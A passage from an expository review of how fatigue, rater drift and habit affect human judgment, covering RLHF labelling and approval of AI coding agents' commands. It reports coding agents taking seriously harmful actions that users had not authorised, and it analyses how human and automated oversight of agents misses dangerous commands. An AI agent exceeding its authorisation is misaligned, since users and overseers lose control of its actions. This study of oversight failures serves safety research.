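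In *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare*, Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues (2025) tried to avoid these problems. They studied nurses on a Swedish telephone advice line, who rate how urgently each caller needs care on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and methods before they had access to the data. They predicted that tired nurses would give higher urgency ratings as a precaution, and would more often choose their own usual rating for that type of call.

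In the early afternoon, the morning and afternoon shifts overlap and take calls from the same queue. By then the morning nurses had worked for 6.5 hours and taken about 26 calls, while the afternoon nurses had worked for little more than half an hour and taken about four. Across 9,648 calls, the morning nurses' urgency ratings were only 0.05 standard deviations higher than the afternoon nurses', with an interval from almost zero to 0.10. The morning nurses were not clearly more likely to choose their usual rating. Nurses also did not show more of the predicted signs of fatigue before a break than after it.

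The researchers report that their data favoured "no effect" by at least 22 to 1 in every test. These ratios overstate the evidence because their statistical model was set up so that effects of several points were likely, on a scale only four points long. With that setup, any small effect counts as evidence for no effect. If the model had been set up for effects of around 0.3 points, the urgency result from the overlapping shifts would not clearly favour either an effect or no effect. The interval is better evidence, because it rules out effects larger than about 0.15 points.

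Nurses in the study gave the highest urgency rating to 14.8% of calls at about eight in the morning and 21.1% at about midnight. People who call at midnight may simply be more ill, but without the comparison between shifts, the increase could easily be mistaken for decision fatigue.

However, Andersson and colleagues did not measure how tired the nurses felt or whether their ratings were correct. If a nurse rated some callers as too urgent and as many others as not urgent enough, the average rating would stay the same. The nurses also used software that guided them through each patient's symptoms, which may have protected their judgment. The study is strong evidence that a full shift does not push nurses far towards caution or habit, but much weaker evidence that it does not lead to more mistakes.

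### From clock hands to long answers

In most vigilance experiments, the signal is brief and the watcher cannot go back to it, whereas a rater can look again at a wrong dosage on the page. Klein and Feltmate report that by 1971 the psychologist Donald Broadbent had concluded that detection does not fall over time when signals stay in view. Other early research linked losses of sensitivity to displays that change at least once every 2.5 seconds. The later meta-analysis found such losses in slower tasks too, but seeing a new pair every four minutes is still much slower than the tasks in these experiments. The experiments are more relevant to someone who watches an agent's log scroll past.

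Results are less consistent for tasks that require thought than for tasks that require careful looking. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes in a Cognitive Monitoring Task*, Gyles, Yamani and McCarley showed people four three-digit numbers every 1.5 seconds for 12 minutes. Participants had to judge whether the numbers came from normal network activity, which averaged 490, or from an attack, which averaged 510. One set in five came from an attack.

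Among the 180 people in the analysis, hits and false alarms each fell by only about one percentage point between the first four minutes and the last four. Lapses rose from about 5% of trials to 7%, and people became less likely to guess "attack" during a lapse. But they also got better at estimating the average, which offset some of the harm. Twelve minutes is short, and averaging four numbers is much simpler than following an argument, but the experiment suggests that practice can hide a loss of attention. A rater whose accuracy is stable in her first week may therefore be getting better at the task while paying less attention to it.

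The effect of rarity on the criterion probably applies to people who read AI outputs. It has a clear rationale, and the mammography readers adopted a stricter criterion even though they were experts and their images stayed on the screen. Competing tasks are likely to matter too, since an overseer cannot read a log while answering messages.

The reassuring part of the mammography results is harder to apply to rating AI answers. Readers worked 25% faster by the end of a long session and lost little accuracy, perhaps because experts can sometimes tell within a quarter of a second that an image contains something abnormal. A rater can't tell at a glance that one dosage in a three-page answer is ten times too high, and a rater who speeds up by 25% is more likely to skip the line with the error.

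## Why do raters drift, and is load the cause?

Rater drift is a systematic change over time in how severely or how consistently a person judges. Most of the evidence comes from people who mark exams. Long hours seem to make them less accurate, but many raters hardly drift, and the rest drift in different directions. Fatigue is one of several possible causes, and no study seems to have measured raters' load and drift together.

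### What changes when a rater drifts

Suppose the medical rater scores single answers from 1 to 5 instead of comparing pairs. Over a month, her scoring could change in several ways:

- *Severity*: an answer that would have got a 4 in the first week now gets a 3.
- *Consistency*: her average stays the same, but her scores for equally good answers are more scattered.
- *Use of the scale*: she stops giving 1s and 5s and gives nearly everything a 3.

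An employer who tracks only her average score would notice only the change in severity. *Detecting differential rater functioning over time (DRIFT)* (2001) describes similar patterns and names one pair of them "practice" and "fatigue". But a pattern in the scores does not show its cause. A rater's accuracy could also fall because she is bored or has forgotten part of the instructions. A rater who has always been erratic, like the person who gave one greeting scores of 10, 50 and 100, has not necessarily drifted.

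A change in a rater's severity would not show in her pairwise comparisons, but her choices could still drift if she started to value something different, such as brevity.

### How to put a number on severity

A falling average could mean that the rater has become stricter or that the answers have got worse. Many-facet Rasch models try to separate the two. Eckes (2009), in *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement*, explains that the basic Rasch model covers only the people who take a test and the questions, while the many-facet version adds others, such as the raters and the scoring criteria. To track drift, researchers give each rater a separate severity for each period:

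$$\ln\frac{P_k}{P_{k-1}} = \theta_j - \beta_i - \beta_{rt} - d_k$$

*P*ₖ is the probability of score *k*, θⱼ is the quality of answer *j*, and βᵢ is the difficulty of criterion *i*. βᵣₜ is the severity of rater *r* in period *t*, and *d*ₖ is the difficulty of getting score *k* rather than the score below it. Quality, difficulty and severity are all measured in logits, the natural logarithm of the odds.

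If the only scores are pass and fail, the right-hand side is the log-odds of a pass. If it equals 1 for an answer on Monday, that answer has a 73% chance of passing, because 1/(1 + e⁻¹) = 0.73. If the rater is 0.5 logits more severe by Friday, the chance falls to 62%. For an excellent answer that starts at 3 logits, the same drift lowers the chance only from 95% to 92%, so drift matters most for borderline answers.

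The model still needs well-designed data, because if every rater becomes 0.5 logits stricter in the same week, the scores look the same as if every answer had become 0.5 logits worse.

### Scoring over hours and days

*A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift* reports on ten people who scored 134 student essays over four days, a quarter each day. Each rater had the essays in a different random order, so the later ones were not systematically worse. The table shows how much each rater's severity had changed since the first day, converted to logits.

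| Rater | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 2 | +0.31 | +0.31 | +0.31 |
| Rater 4 | −0.61 | +0.03 | +0.37 |
| Rater 6 | −0.49 | −0.78 | −0.66 |
| Rater 8 | +0.31 | +0.34 | +0.31 |
| Rater 9 (one of six fairly stable raters) | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Average of all ten | −0.09 | −0.06 | −0.04 |

The raters' average severity hardly changed, so it seems unlikely that a build-up of fatigue made them all stricter or all more lenient. Most raters changed far less than they differed from one another. On the first day, the strictest rater was 2.3 logits more severe than the most lenient.

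However, the raters could sleep between sessions, so daily averages might miss a change that builds up over an afternoon and disappears overnight. The model also assumes that a rater's severity changes little from one day to the next, so it could smooth out some real changes. It did detect a large change when the researchers told another rater to become gradually stricter, estimating a rise of 2.6 logits in that rater's severity.

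*A study on the impact of fatigue on human raters* (Ling, Mollaun and Xi, 2014) compared four work schedules among 72 people who scored recorded answers from the TOEFL, a test of English. Of about 14,000 answers, 5,446 already had a "true" score, used to check accuracy. Accuracy was high overall, but raters with shorter shifts or sessions were on average more productive, accurate and consistent. The most accurate and consistent group worked six hours a day in three two-hour sessions.

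This is better evidence for fatigue than a decline over one session would be, because the schedules differed and the researchers knew the right scores. It also suggests that the length of a session can matter as much as the length of the day. But Ling and colleagues define a session as continuous time on a task, so raters may have benefited from changing tasks as well as from resting.

Severe drops in accuracy within a session seem to be rare. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) examined data from 2,571 online workers who each labelled 200 photographs. Only 18 became more than 10 percentage points less accurate in the second half. If no one's underlying accuracy had changed, chance would have produced one or two such drops. However, naming what is in a photograph is much easier than checking a dosage, and 200 photographs is a short job.

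Drift can also have little effect on the final result. Measurement Inc.'s *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* describes how raters' severity changed from one round of school testing to the next. Mathematics scoring was fairly stable. In English, raters became slightly stricter on short answers, and on essays they became stricter in some respects and more lenient in others. The estimated effect on a student's final score was less than one point, on tests whose scores spanned 432 to 582 points. Opposite changes can cancel out in a student's final score because it combines many judgments, but they would not in a single decision about whether an AI answer is dangerous.

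### What else changes over time?

Fatigue builds up as people work, but so do several other things that can change their scores.

| Cause | Example | How it differs from fatigue |
|---|---|---|
| Learning the task | The rater now recognises a dosage error she used to miss | The change survives a night's rest |
| Changed instructions | Raters must now mark down answers that lack a warning | It starts on a known date, in rested raters too |
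| Recent items | An average answer seems good after five poor ones | It depends on the items just before, not on hours worked |
| Changing AI outputs | A new version of the chatbot gives longer answers | Scores for old answers stay the same |
| Raters leaving | The most lenient rater resigns | The team's average changes, but no individual does |

Practice does not always make people more accurate. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts* (2025), participants judged whether a person or an AI had written each text. The odds of a correct answer rose by about 5% per text, or 70% over ten texts, among those who were told after each text whether they were right. Those without feedback did not improve significantly. Many raters get no feedback, so their scores may change without becoming more accurate.

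Raters may have drifted in *Eroding the Truth-Default* (2026). Early in a session, they became more willing to rate texts as machine-written, and then their ratings levelled off. The paper interprets this as learning, but on average they rated human and AI texts about the same. A simpler explanation is that they changed their criterion for calling a text machine-written and became more suspicious of all the texts.

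The items a rater has just scored can influence the next score in either direction. In early experiments, mostly with untrained raters, a mediocre essay scored higher after poor essays than after good ones, a contrast effect. An analysis of scores from the US medical licensing exam also found contrast. *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings* (Zhao, Andersson and colleagues, 2017) reports the opposite effect, called assimilation, in a Chinese university entrance exam. Over five days, 88 raters gave 146,727 scores to 67,500 essays, which a computer distributed at random. When more of a rater's previous nine scores were high, the next score tended to be higher too. The effect was weaker among more experienced raters.

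Slow drift could produce the same pattern. A rater who is lenient all morning gives consecutive essays high scores even if no essay influences the next, so the order of the scores alone makes it hard to tell drift from assimilation. Zhao and colleagues also cite research in which assimilation was weaker when more time passed between ratings. If so, a pause could improve scoring even for raters who are not tired, so the benefit of a break does not prove that fatigue was the problem.

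Events outside the job also matter. Among the three students who labelled tweets in Setswana, agreement (kappa) fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues point out that the sharpest fall came around course deadlines and tests, and that the students spread the later batches over many more days. Longer tweets were hardly more likely to cause disagreement, so harder material is probably not the explanation. The students may have had less attention to spare, or may have forgotten how they had labelled earlier tweets.

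Changes in the AI are especially easy to confuse with changes in the team of reviewers. In *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026), human reviewers scored a conversational AI agent over several months. One reviewer scored its response delays 1.40 standard deviations lower than her colleague did, but the two nearly agreed on how it structured a conversation. If she had joined or left halfway through, the agent's average score would have shifted without any change in the agent. Correcting all her scores by the same amount would not have solved the problem, because her severity depended on what she was scoring.

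The paper's remedy is to have one person score part of every batch and to give some items to two people. The scores given by the reviewer who covered every batch rose by 0.124 standard deviations a month. The paper treats this as improvement in the agent, but the reviewer could have become more lenient. This is less likely because the gap between the two reviewers showed no trend, though the gap would also stay the same if both became more lenient at the same rate.

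### Anchor items, random order and crossed schedules

An anchor item is one that raters score again later without being told that it is a repeat. *Who Drifted* (2026) explains that when an AI system judges other AI systems, only a change in the judge can change the scores of anchor items, because the items themselves never change. The same reasoning applies to people, except that they may remember an item and repeat their old score, which would hide their drift.

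Suppose the medical rater's average score falls from 3.8 to 3.3 over a month, while her average for a set of anchor answers falls from 3.7 to 3.4. Then 0.3 points of the 0.5-point fall come from her stricter scoring, and the other 0.2 from worse answers.

Random order prevents a difference between early and late items from looking like a change in the rater. It also keeps a real change in the rater from biasing comparisons between groups of items. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people labelled the wording of passages from research papers. Each person's items included 80 hidden repeats, and they kept their original label for 61 and 67 of these. One of them called 5.6% of passages from 2026 papers annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, which that person labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch, so fatigue during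 a session is an unlikely cause of the increase. The passages came in random order, so the increase affected all groups of papers about equally.

Neither method separates fatigue from learning. For that, the hours someone has worked must vary separately from her experience. In a simple version of the Rasch model, her severity could be

$$\beta_{rt} = \beta_{r0} + a\,h_t + b\,n_t$$

where *h* is the number of hours since her last rest and *n* is the number of items she has ever scored. Fatigue affects *a* and learning affects *b*. In a single session, *h* and *n* rise together, so researchers cannot estimate the two effects separately. Over several days, *h* returns to zero each morning while *n* keeps growing.

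A crossed schedule, in which half the raters start in the morning and half after lunch, also helps. Both groups score the same anchor items in the early afternoon. The comparison of Swedish nurses on overlapping shifts used the same idea. To test load itself, researchers would also have to vary the difficulty of the items scored between the anchors while keeping the hours the same.

### Studies of people who rate AI outputs

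Few studies have tracked how the same people's ratings of AI outputs change over time. The main one is Zhang, Wang and Chen's *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025). They asked 63 researchers at Duke University to score seven research ideas from 0 to 10 twice, typically about three weeks apart. Each time, six of the ideas came from an AI system. The seventh came from a published paper and was the same both times, though nobody had told the participants it would return.

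The score for the repeated idea rose by 0.44 points on average, but the 95% confidence interval was −0.12 to 1.01, so it may not have risen at all. The evidence that individuals were inconsistent is better. Their first and second scores had a correlation of 0.59, on a measure that also falls when scores shift up or down overall and equals 1 only when they are identical. Zhang and colleagues calculate that one person's score for an idea would have to change by about 4.4 points to be confident that her opinion had really changed.

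Random errors partly cancel out over many anchor items, but detecting a half-point drift in one person with the same confidence would still take about (4.4/0.5)² ≈ 77 repeated ideas. A change that a whole team shares is much easier to detect.

Between the two rounds, the researchers used the first set of scores to tune how the AI system selected ideas. The newly selected ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the earlier ones, but the score for the repeated human idea rose by more than that. Subtracting each person's change on the repeated idea left a difference of −0.16, with an interval from −0.77 to 0.45. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvement disappeared. A more cautious reading is that drift could explain the improvement, but a real gain of nearly half a point is also within the interval.

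The AI ideas that appeared in both rounds, on average 2.78 of the six, are another reason for caution. Scores rose by 0.57 among the AI ideas that were not repeated and by 0.29 among all AI ideas, which implies that the repeated ideas' scores hardly changed. If the repeated ideas had served as the anchors, there would have been almost no drift to subtract. However, the system chose them partly for their good first scores, some of which were probably good by luck. Their second scores would then tend to fall, which could hide a rise in leniency.

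Neither the time of day nor an idea's position in the survey significantly affected scores for the repeated idea. The survey took only 20 to 30 minutes, so this result is weak evidence about the effects of fatigue. Zhang and colleagues suggest that familiarity with the scoring criteria may have reduced participants' cognitive load in the second round, but they found only limited support for this.

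Other recent studies mostly measured whether people repeat their judgments:

- In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers again after three days. They preferred the same answer in 68% of 75 comparisons, and were less consistent when their first preference had been slight.
- In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two AI responses were. Their ratings were highly stable after a substantial delay, even with the two responses in reverse order.
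- In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), judges read pairs of documents and picked the one that seemed human-written. They picked one type of document 45.9% of the time early in a session, 45.7% in the middle and 46.0% at the end. They were not far from guessing, though, so fatigue had little accuracy to reduce.

Similarity may be easier to judge consistently than preference, since a rater does not have to decide what she values. None of these results shows a steady drift or links a change in ratings to load.

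### How drift could reach a trained model

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk propose that developers could pass drift on to a chatbot. Their term *rater state* covers a person's mood, attention and self-control while she works. Suppose she prefers answer A with probability *p*₀ in her normal state, and that a fraction *f* of all labels come from a different state, which changes this probability by δ. The share of labels that favour A is then

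$$\bar{p} = (1-f)\,p_0 + f\,(p_0 + \delta) = p_0 + f\delta$$

For example, raters might prefer a careful answer 60% of the time when rested and 40% when exhausted. If 30% of the labels come from exhausted raters, the careful answer is preferred in 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 54% of all labels. Reward models usually score answers so that the gap between two scores equals the log-odds of choosing one answer over the other. Including the exhausted raters' labels reduces that gap from ln(0.60/0.40) = 0.41 to ln(0.54/0.46) = 0.16.

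Collecting more labels does not remove this shift, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out in a large dataset the way random errors do. A million labels collected under the same conditions would only give a more precise estimate of 54%.

Raters who share an employer, a schedule and the same disturbing material may also change together. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk imagine 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between the judgments of people in the same group. These raters' labels would give an estimate only as precise as one from 48 independent raters, though the correlation wouldn't change the average shift.

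Training can then magnify the error. Developers usually limit how far reinforcement learning can move a chatbot from its starting point, and a parameter λ sets the strength of the limit. In the ideal case, a change of Δ*r* in the reward gap multiplies the odds of one answer over the other by e^(Δ*r*/λ). Suppose λ is 0.1 and the chatbot was originally equally likely to give either answer. Training on the rested raters' labels would make the careful answer about 58 times as likely as the other, compared with about 5 times for the mixed labels.

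In this example, the chatbot is still trained toward the right answer, but it might not be when raters are more evenly split. If rested raters preferred the careful answer 52% of the time and exhaustion had the same effect, they would choose it only 46% of the time when exhausted, and the reward model would learn the wrong preference from their ratings.

These numbers are only illustrations. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suspect that raters under long psychological strain prefer answers that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support, but they have only planned an audit and have not measured this effect. Most of the evidence of strain comes from content moderators, who screen violent or abusive material, not from people who compare chatbot answers. Distress is also different from cognitive load, since an upset rater may have plenty of spare mental capacity, so even if the hypothesis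 is right, it would not show that load causes drift.

The planned audit would give 200 prompts to several models and measure whether emotional support is concentrated in replies about trauma and loneliness. A pilot would test these measures by comparing three training stages of Tulu 3, a public model. The pilot is not meant to test the cause, and GPT-4o, not people, provided the preference ratings for the new comparisons used to train Tulu 3. Companies could also have made their chatbots warmer on purpose.

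Directly testing whether load causes drift requires records of individual raters, which public datasets usually lack. The hypothesis would be weaker if raters' choices stayed stable once researchers controlled for topic, model version and instructions. The usual check on a reward model compares its predictions with held-out labels from the same raters, so it would not reveal a shift that those labels also contain. A developer could instead ask rested raters to relabel a random sample.

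## When does review become rubber-stamping?

Review becomes rubber-stamping when a person approves items without checking them closely enough to catch one that should be refused. A high approval rate does not prove rubber-stamping, because a careful reviewer will also approve nearly all items if nearly all are good. Overload is only one possible reason people approve without looking. Some have learned to trust the system, and others never had the time or information to review its output.

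### Is a high approval rate proof?

Suppose a programmer's agent asks for permission 1,000 times in a month, and five of the requests are dangerous. If he refuses exactly those five, he approves 99.5%. If he clicks "allow" without reading, he approves 100%. If he approves all five but refuses 30 harmless requests because he would have done the job differently, he approves 97%, and his approval rate makes him look the most careful.

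Hospitals have a similar problem. When doctors prescribe a drug, software may warn them of an allergy or a dangerous combination, but they can override the warning. Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020), in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, reviewed 23 studies in which doctors overrode between 46% and 96% of warnings. Experts who checked the records judged between 29% and 100% of these overrides appropriate.

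*Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports that only 7.3% of 382 warnings were clinically relevant, so the software needed correcting more than the doctors' responses did. The researchers had picked drugs whose warnings doctors often overrode, so the figure for all warnings may be higher. In contrast, *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients* reports that doctors overrode 78.2% of warnings about drugs and kidney function, and that only 29.4% of a sample of 289 overrides were appropriate. Someone had to check the decisions to find this difference, because the override rates alone would not have revealed it.

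### Permission prompts in Claude Code

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users for permission before it runs certain commands. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans that the agent presents for approval. An earlier Anthropic article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gives an approval rate of 93%.

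Anthropic suggests that many users approve requests by reflex. The rejected plans show that users are willing to refuse some things, but users have more reasons to reject a plan than a command. A programmer might want a different design, whereas most commands only carry out work he has already agreed to.

Users' settings are better evidence that they don't want to review every command. By June 2026, 62% had at some point switched off the permission checks or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off. These users have openly stopped reviewing, which is different from rubber-stamping. Their choices make the 97% figure harder to interpret, because it covers only the requests that users have not turned off.

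Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The agent took a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode, where an automated check approves or blocks each action. However, users could choose their mode, and they may have kept manual approval for riskier work.

### One dangerous command

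Anthropic also tested people directly. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. They worked with the agent in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt, though approving it did no damage.

Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command came early in a session and about 5% when it came after 50 or more other prompts. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including all but six of those the testers had refused.

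So most testers approved something they should have refused, which the 97% figure could not have shown. It is less clear how far this result applies to ordinary work. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real harm. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic reports no measure of their cognitive load, so the study only provides evidence about the number of prompts.

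Anthropic was also testing its own product, and it announced in the same article that auto mode would become the default for most individual and team plans. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that people who have to approve actions constantly will not do it safely. But he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claim that auto mode stops outsiders from hijacking the agent.

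The fall from 17% to 5% may not be a fall in anyone's attention. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and Anthropic does not say whether it chose the position of the command at random. If people who click quickly get through more prompts, those who reached 50 may have been careless from the start. Suppose careful testers always refuse 25% of dangerous commands and careless ones 5%. If 60% of the testers in the early group were careful and nobody in the late group was, the refusal rates would be

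$$0.6 \times 25\% + 0.4 \times 5\% = 17\% \quad \text{(early)}, \qquad 5\% \quad \text{(late)}$$

This matches Anthropic's figures, although none of these imaginary testers changed during the session. Assigning the position at random would have largely ruled this out.

### How often did testers refuse safe commands?

Even if the testers did change, 17% and 5% are only hit rates. Anthropic does not report how often they refused safe commands, so nobody can tell whether they got worse at recognising danger or only became more reluctant to refuse. Claude Code users refuse 3% of requests in ordinary work. If the testers also began by refusing 3% of safe commands, at least three things could have happened later:

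| What changed after 50 prompts | Safe commands refused | Sensitivity (d′) | Criterion (c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testers got worse at recognising danger | 3% → 3% | 0.93 → 0.24 | 1.42 → 1.76 |
| Testers stopped reading 71% of prompts and approved those | 3% → 0.9% | 0.93 → 0.73 | 1.42 → 2.01 |
| Testers needed more evidence before refusing | 3% → 0.5% | 0.93 → 0.93 | 1.42 → 2.11 |

Only the pattern in the middle row is rubber-stamping in the strict sense, and showing people fewer prompts might prevent it. In the top row, testers refuse safe commands as often as before but miss more dangerous ones, so explaining each command more clearly might help more than fewer prompts would. The pattern in the bottom row could be sensible if dangerous commands are rare and missing one would do little harm.

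The testers must have seen thousands of safe prompts between them, so Anthropic may well have the data to work out which row is closest.

A browser game shows how much false alarms matter. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* describes 409,000 decisions by players who approved or refused an agent's commands against the clock. About 35% of players caught every threat, but only 21% did so while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands. The average player caught two-thirds of the threats, far more than Anthropic's testers did. However, about 34% of the commands were threats and the game warned players about them, so the conditions were closer to a test than to ordinary work.

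An automated check needs the same scrutiny, because one that blocked everything would stop every dangerous command but also every harmless one. In its earlier article, Anthropic reports that auto mode blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic also states that auto mode should not replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

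### Overload, habit or trust?

People often call careless approval "fatigue", whatever the cause. The causes would leave different signs, though, and they need different remedies.

| Cause | What the programmer might say | Evidence that would support it | Likely remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overload | "I had six agents waiting." | He approves more when he is busy and recovers when he isn't | Less work at one time |
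| Habituation | "I didn't notice that this one was different." | He also clicks through in quiet hours, but stops when a prompt looks new | Fewer prompts, and a distinct look for serious ones |
| Learned trust | "It has never been wrong." | His checks become rarer as the agent's record grows, and return after a failure | Accurate information about how often the agent fails |
| Lack of time, information or authority | "I couldn't have checked it anyway." | He approves without checking from the first day, even when rested | A different job or a different tool |

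Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from habituation as causes of alert fatigue. They examined about 1.6 million drug warnings and reminders that software showed to 112 clinicians in and around New York. If overload was the cause, clinicians with more work, more complicated patients or more uninformative alerts should accept fewer alerts. If habituation was the cause, clinicians should accept a new reminder less and less often in the months after its introduction.

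The number of reminders per visit had the clearest effect on acceptance. For each additional reminder, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder. For example, if a clinician who gets three per visit accepts 20% of them, one who gets five would accept about 10% (20% × 0.7² = 9.8%), which is also fewer in total, about 0.5 per visit instead of 0.6. But clinicians who had more patients or visits per year were not less likely to accept reminders, and acceptance of six newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

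Ancker and colleagues' results are evidence against simple habituation, but they don't show that overload is the cause either. Visits per year is a crude measure of work, because a clinician may have many visits just from working full-time. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one about the same patient. Ancker and colleagues treat repeats as a source of overload, but someone who has already considered a reminder can reasonably dismiss it the second time. They also cite a study that fits habituation, in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

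Habituation is just as hard to distinguish from learned trust. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code changes that AI agents had proposed to public software projects. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Between reviewers' first and last reviews, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Approval of code written by people fell over the same months, so reviewers had not become more lenient in general.

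Yu and colleagues favour habituation as the explanation, because they would expect people with well-founded trust to approve more but inspect the code as closely as before. However, reviewers often comment because they have found a problem, so better code would lead to more approvals and fewer comments even if reviewers inspected it just as closely. The researchers did not measure the code's quality, which may have improved because the agents received updates during the study.

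The study also suggests that the reviewers' workload was growing, because the median time from submission to review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours. But that time includes waiting in a queue, and nobody measured the workload itself. Only five of the 400 reviewers approved every change, so the study is better evidence of a shift in standards than of outright rubber-stamping.

Experienced users of Claude Code seem to show their trust in the agent more openly, by letting it run without approval. According to The Decoder, new users do this in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises with experience. But *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. They may have switched from approving every step to watching the agent and stepping in, which is a different form of oversight.

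Repeated approval is poor evidence of trust. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that it may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A tool that learned from these approvals to stop asking could therefore stop permanently because a reviewer was tired one afternoon.

### Reviewers who cannot review properly

Some prompts don't give reviewers the information they need to judge an action. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) classifies 290 reports about coding agents and finds problems with user review in 105. In 31 of the reports, the prompt did not explain what the command would do to the user's files. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reviewer's task is data-limited, because studying the prompt more carefully will not reveal the danger. In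 80 reports, actions were approved automatically. Some users had chosen this setting because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

Users also have a reason not to check an agent's work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) point out in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the person who has to prevent harm also wants the agent to finish the task. Clinicians described a similar conflict in an interview study, *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*. They quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart, because they had opened it to do something else.

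Review is rubber-stamping if the reviewer cannot refuse, however carefully she reads. A study of US judges suggests that reviewers may not read carefully even when they can refuse. Police apply to a judge for a search warrant, and the judge can turn them down. In *Unwarranted Warrants?*, de Figueiredo, Hashimoto and Thorley (2025) analysed over 33,000 applications in Utah and found that judges eventually approved 98% of them. The median review took three minutes, and in one case in ten a judge opened, reviewed and approved the application within 60 seconds.

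The review times are stronger evidence of rubber-stamping than the 98% approval rate, which might only mean that the police submit strong applications. At 240 words a minute, a judge can read 720 words in three minutes. After accounting for the documents' length and complexity, de Figueiredo and colleagues conclude that judges probably did not read many of the approved applications carefully or in full. They also cite a 1985 study in which the median review took two minutes and 12 seconds, so quick reviews predate electronic applications.

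Sometimes an organisation builds rubber-stamping into the job. The news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, a large US health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each. Software flagged treatments that did not match the patient's diagnosis, and the doctors approved its output by signing the refusals in batches. Former employees said the doctors did not look at patients' records, and one doctor said it took about ten seconds to sign 50 refusals.

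Making 300,000 decisions takes 100 hours at 1.2 seconds each but would take 25,000 hours at five minutes each, which is two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. Cigna also sent its doctors monthly scorecards showing how many of these cases they had handled. The doctors would probably have reported a low workload on a questionnaire, and rest breaks would not have led them to open the files.

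Cigna disputes this account and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. Cigna (2023) describes the system as simple software, not AI, that matches codes and speeds up payment for common, low-cost treatments. It adds that patients do not lose care, because the review takes place after treatment. Policyholders sued, and a federal judge allowed some of their claims to proceed, according to Courthouse News. The trial is scheduled for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

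### Can a person review too much?

If reviewing wears people out, someone who checks everything might catch fewer faults than someone who checks a well-chosen part. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models this with a formula for the chance *r* that a reviewer catches a fault in her ℓth review:

$$r(\ell) = \max\left(0.2,\; 1 - 0.02 \times \max(0,\, \ell - 25)\right)$$

She catches every fault in her first 25 reviews. Her chance of catching a fault then falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20% at the 65th, and it stays at 20% after that.

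Suppose an agent takes 100 actions and the faults are spread evenly among them. If she reviews all 100, the first 25 reviews contribute 25 to the sum of her chances, the next 40 contribute 23.6 and the last 35 contribute 7:

$$\frac{25 + 23.6 + 7}{100} \approx 56\%$$

Now suppose a filter sends her only 40 of the actions, which contain 80% of the faults, and lets the other 60 through. Her average chance of catching a fault over 40 reviews is 94%, so she catches 0.94 × 80% ≈ 75% of all the faults, more than she caught when she reviewed all 100 actions.

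This depends on a good filter. If the filter picked 40 actions at random, she would catch only 38% of the faults. Reviewing 40 actions catches more faults than reviewing all of them only if those 40 contain more than about 59% of the faults.

The order of review also matters. If she reviews all 100 actions but starts with the riskiest 40, she catches the same 75% of all faults, then about 30% of those in the remaining 60 actions, for a total of 81%. In this model, extra reviews do harm only when they use up her attention before she gets to a dangerous action. Someone who reviews finished work can sort the queue by risk, but the programmer has to answer requests in the order his agent makes them.

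Turan applied the formula to 125 actions, most of them hard to judge, using risk scores from simple rules and an AI model. When the reviewer saw every action, 57% of the dangerous ones got through. The best result came from sending the reviewer 64% of the actions, but 42% of the dangerous ones still got through.

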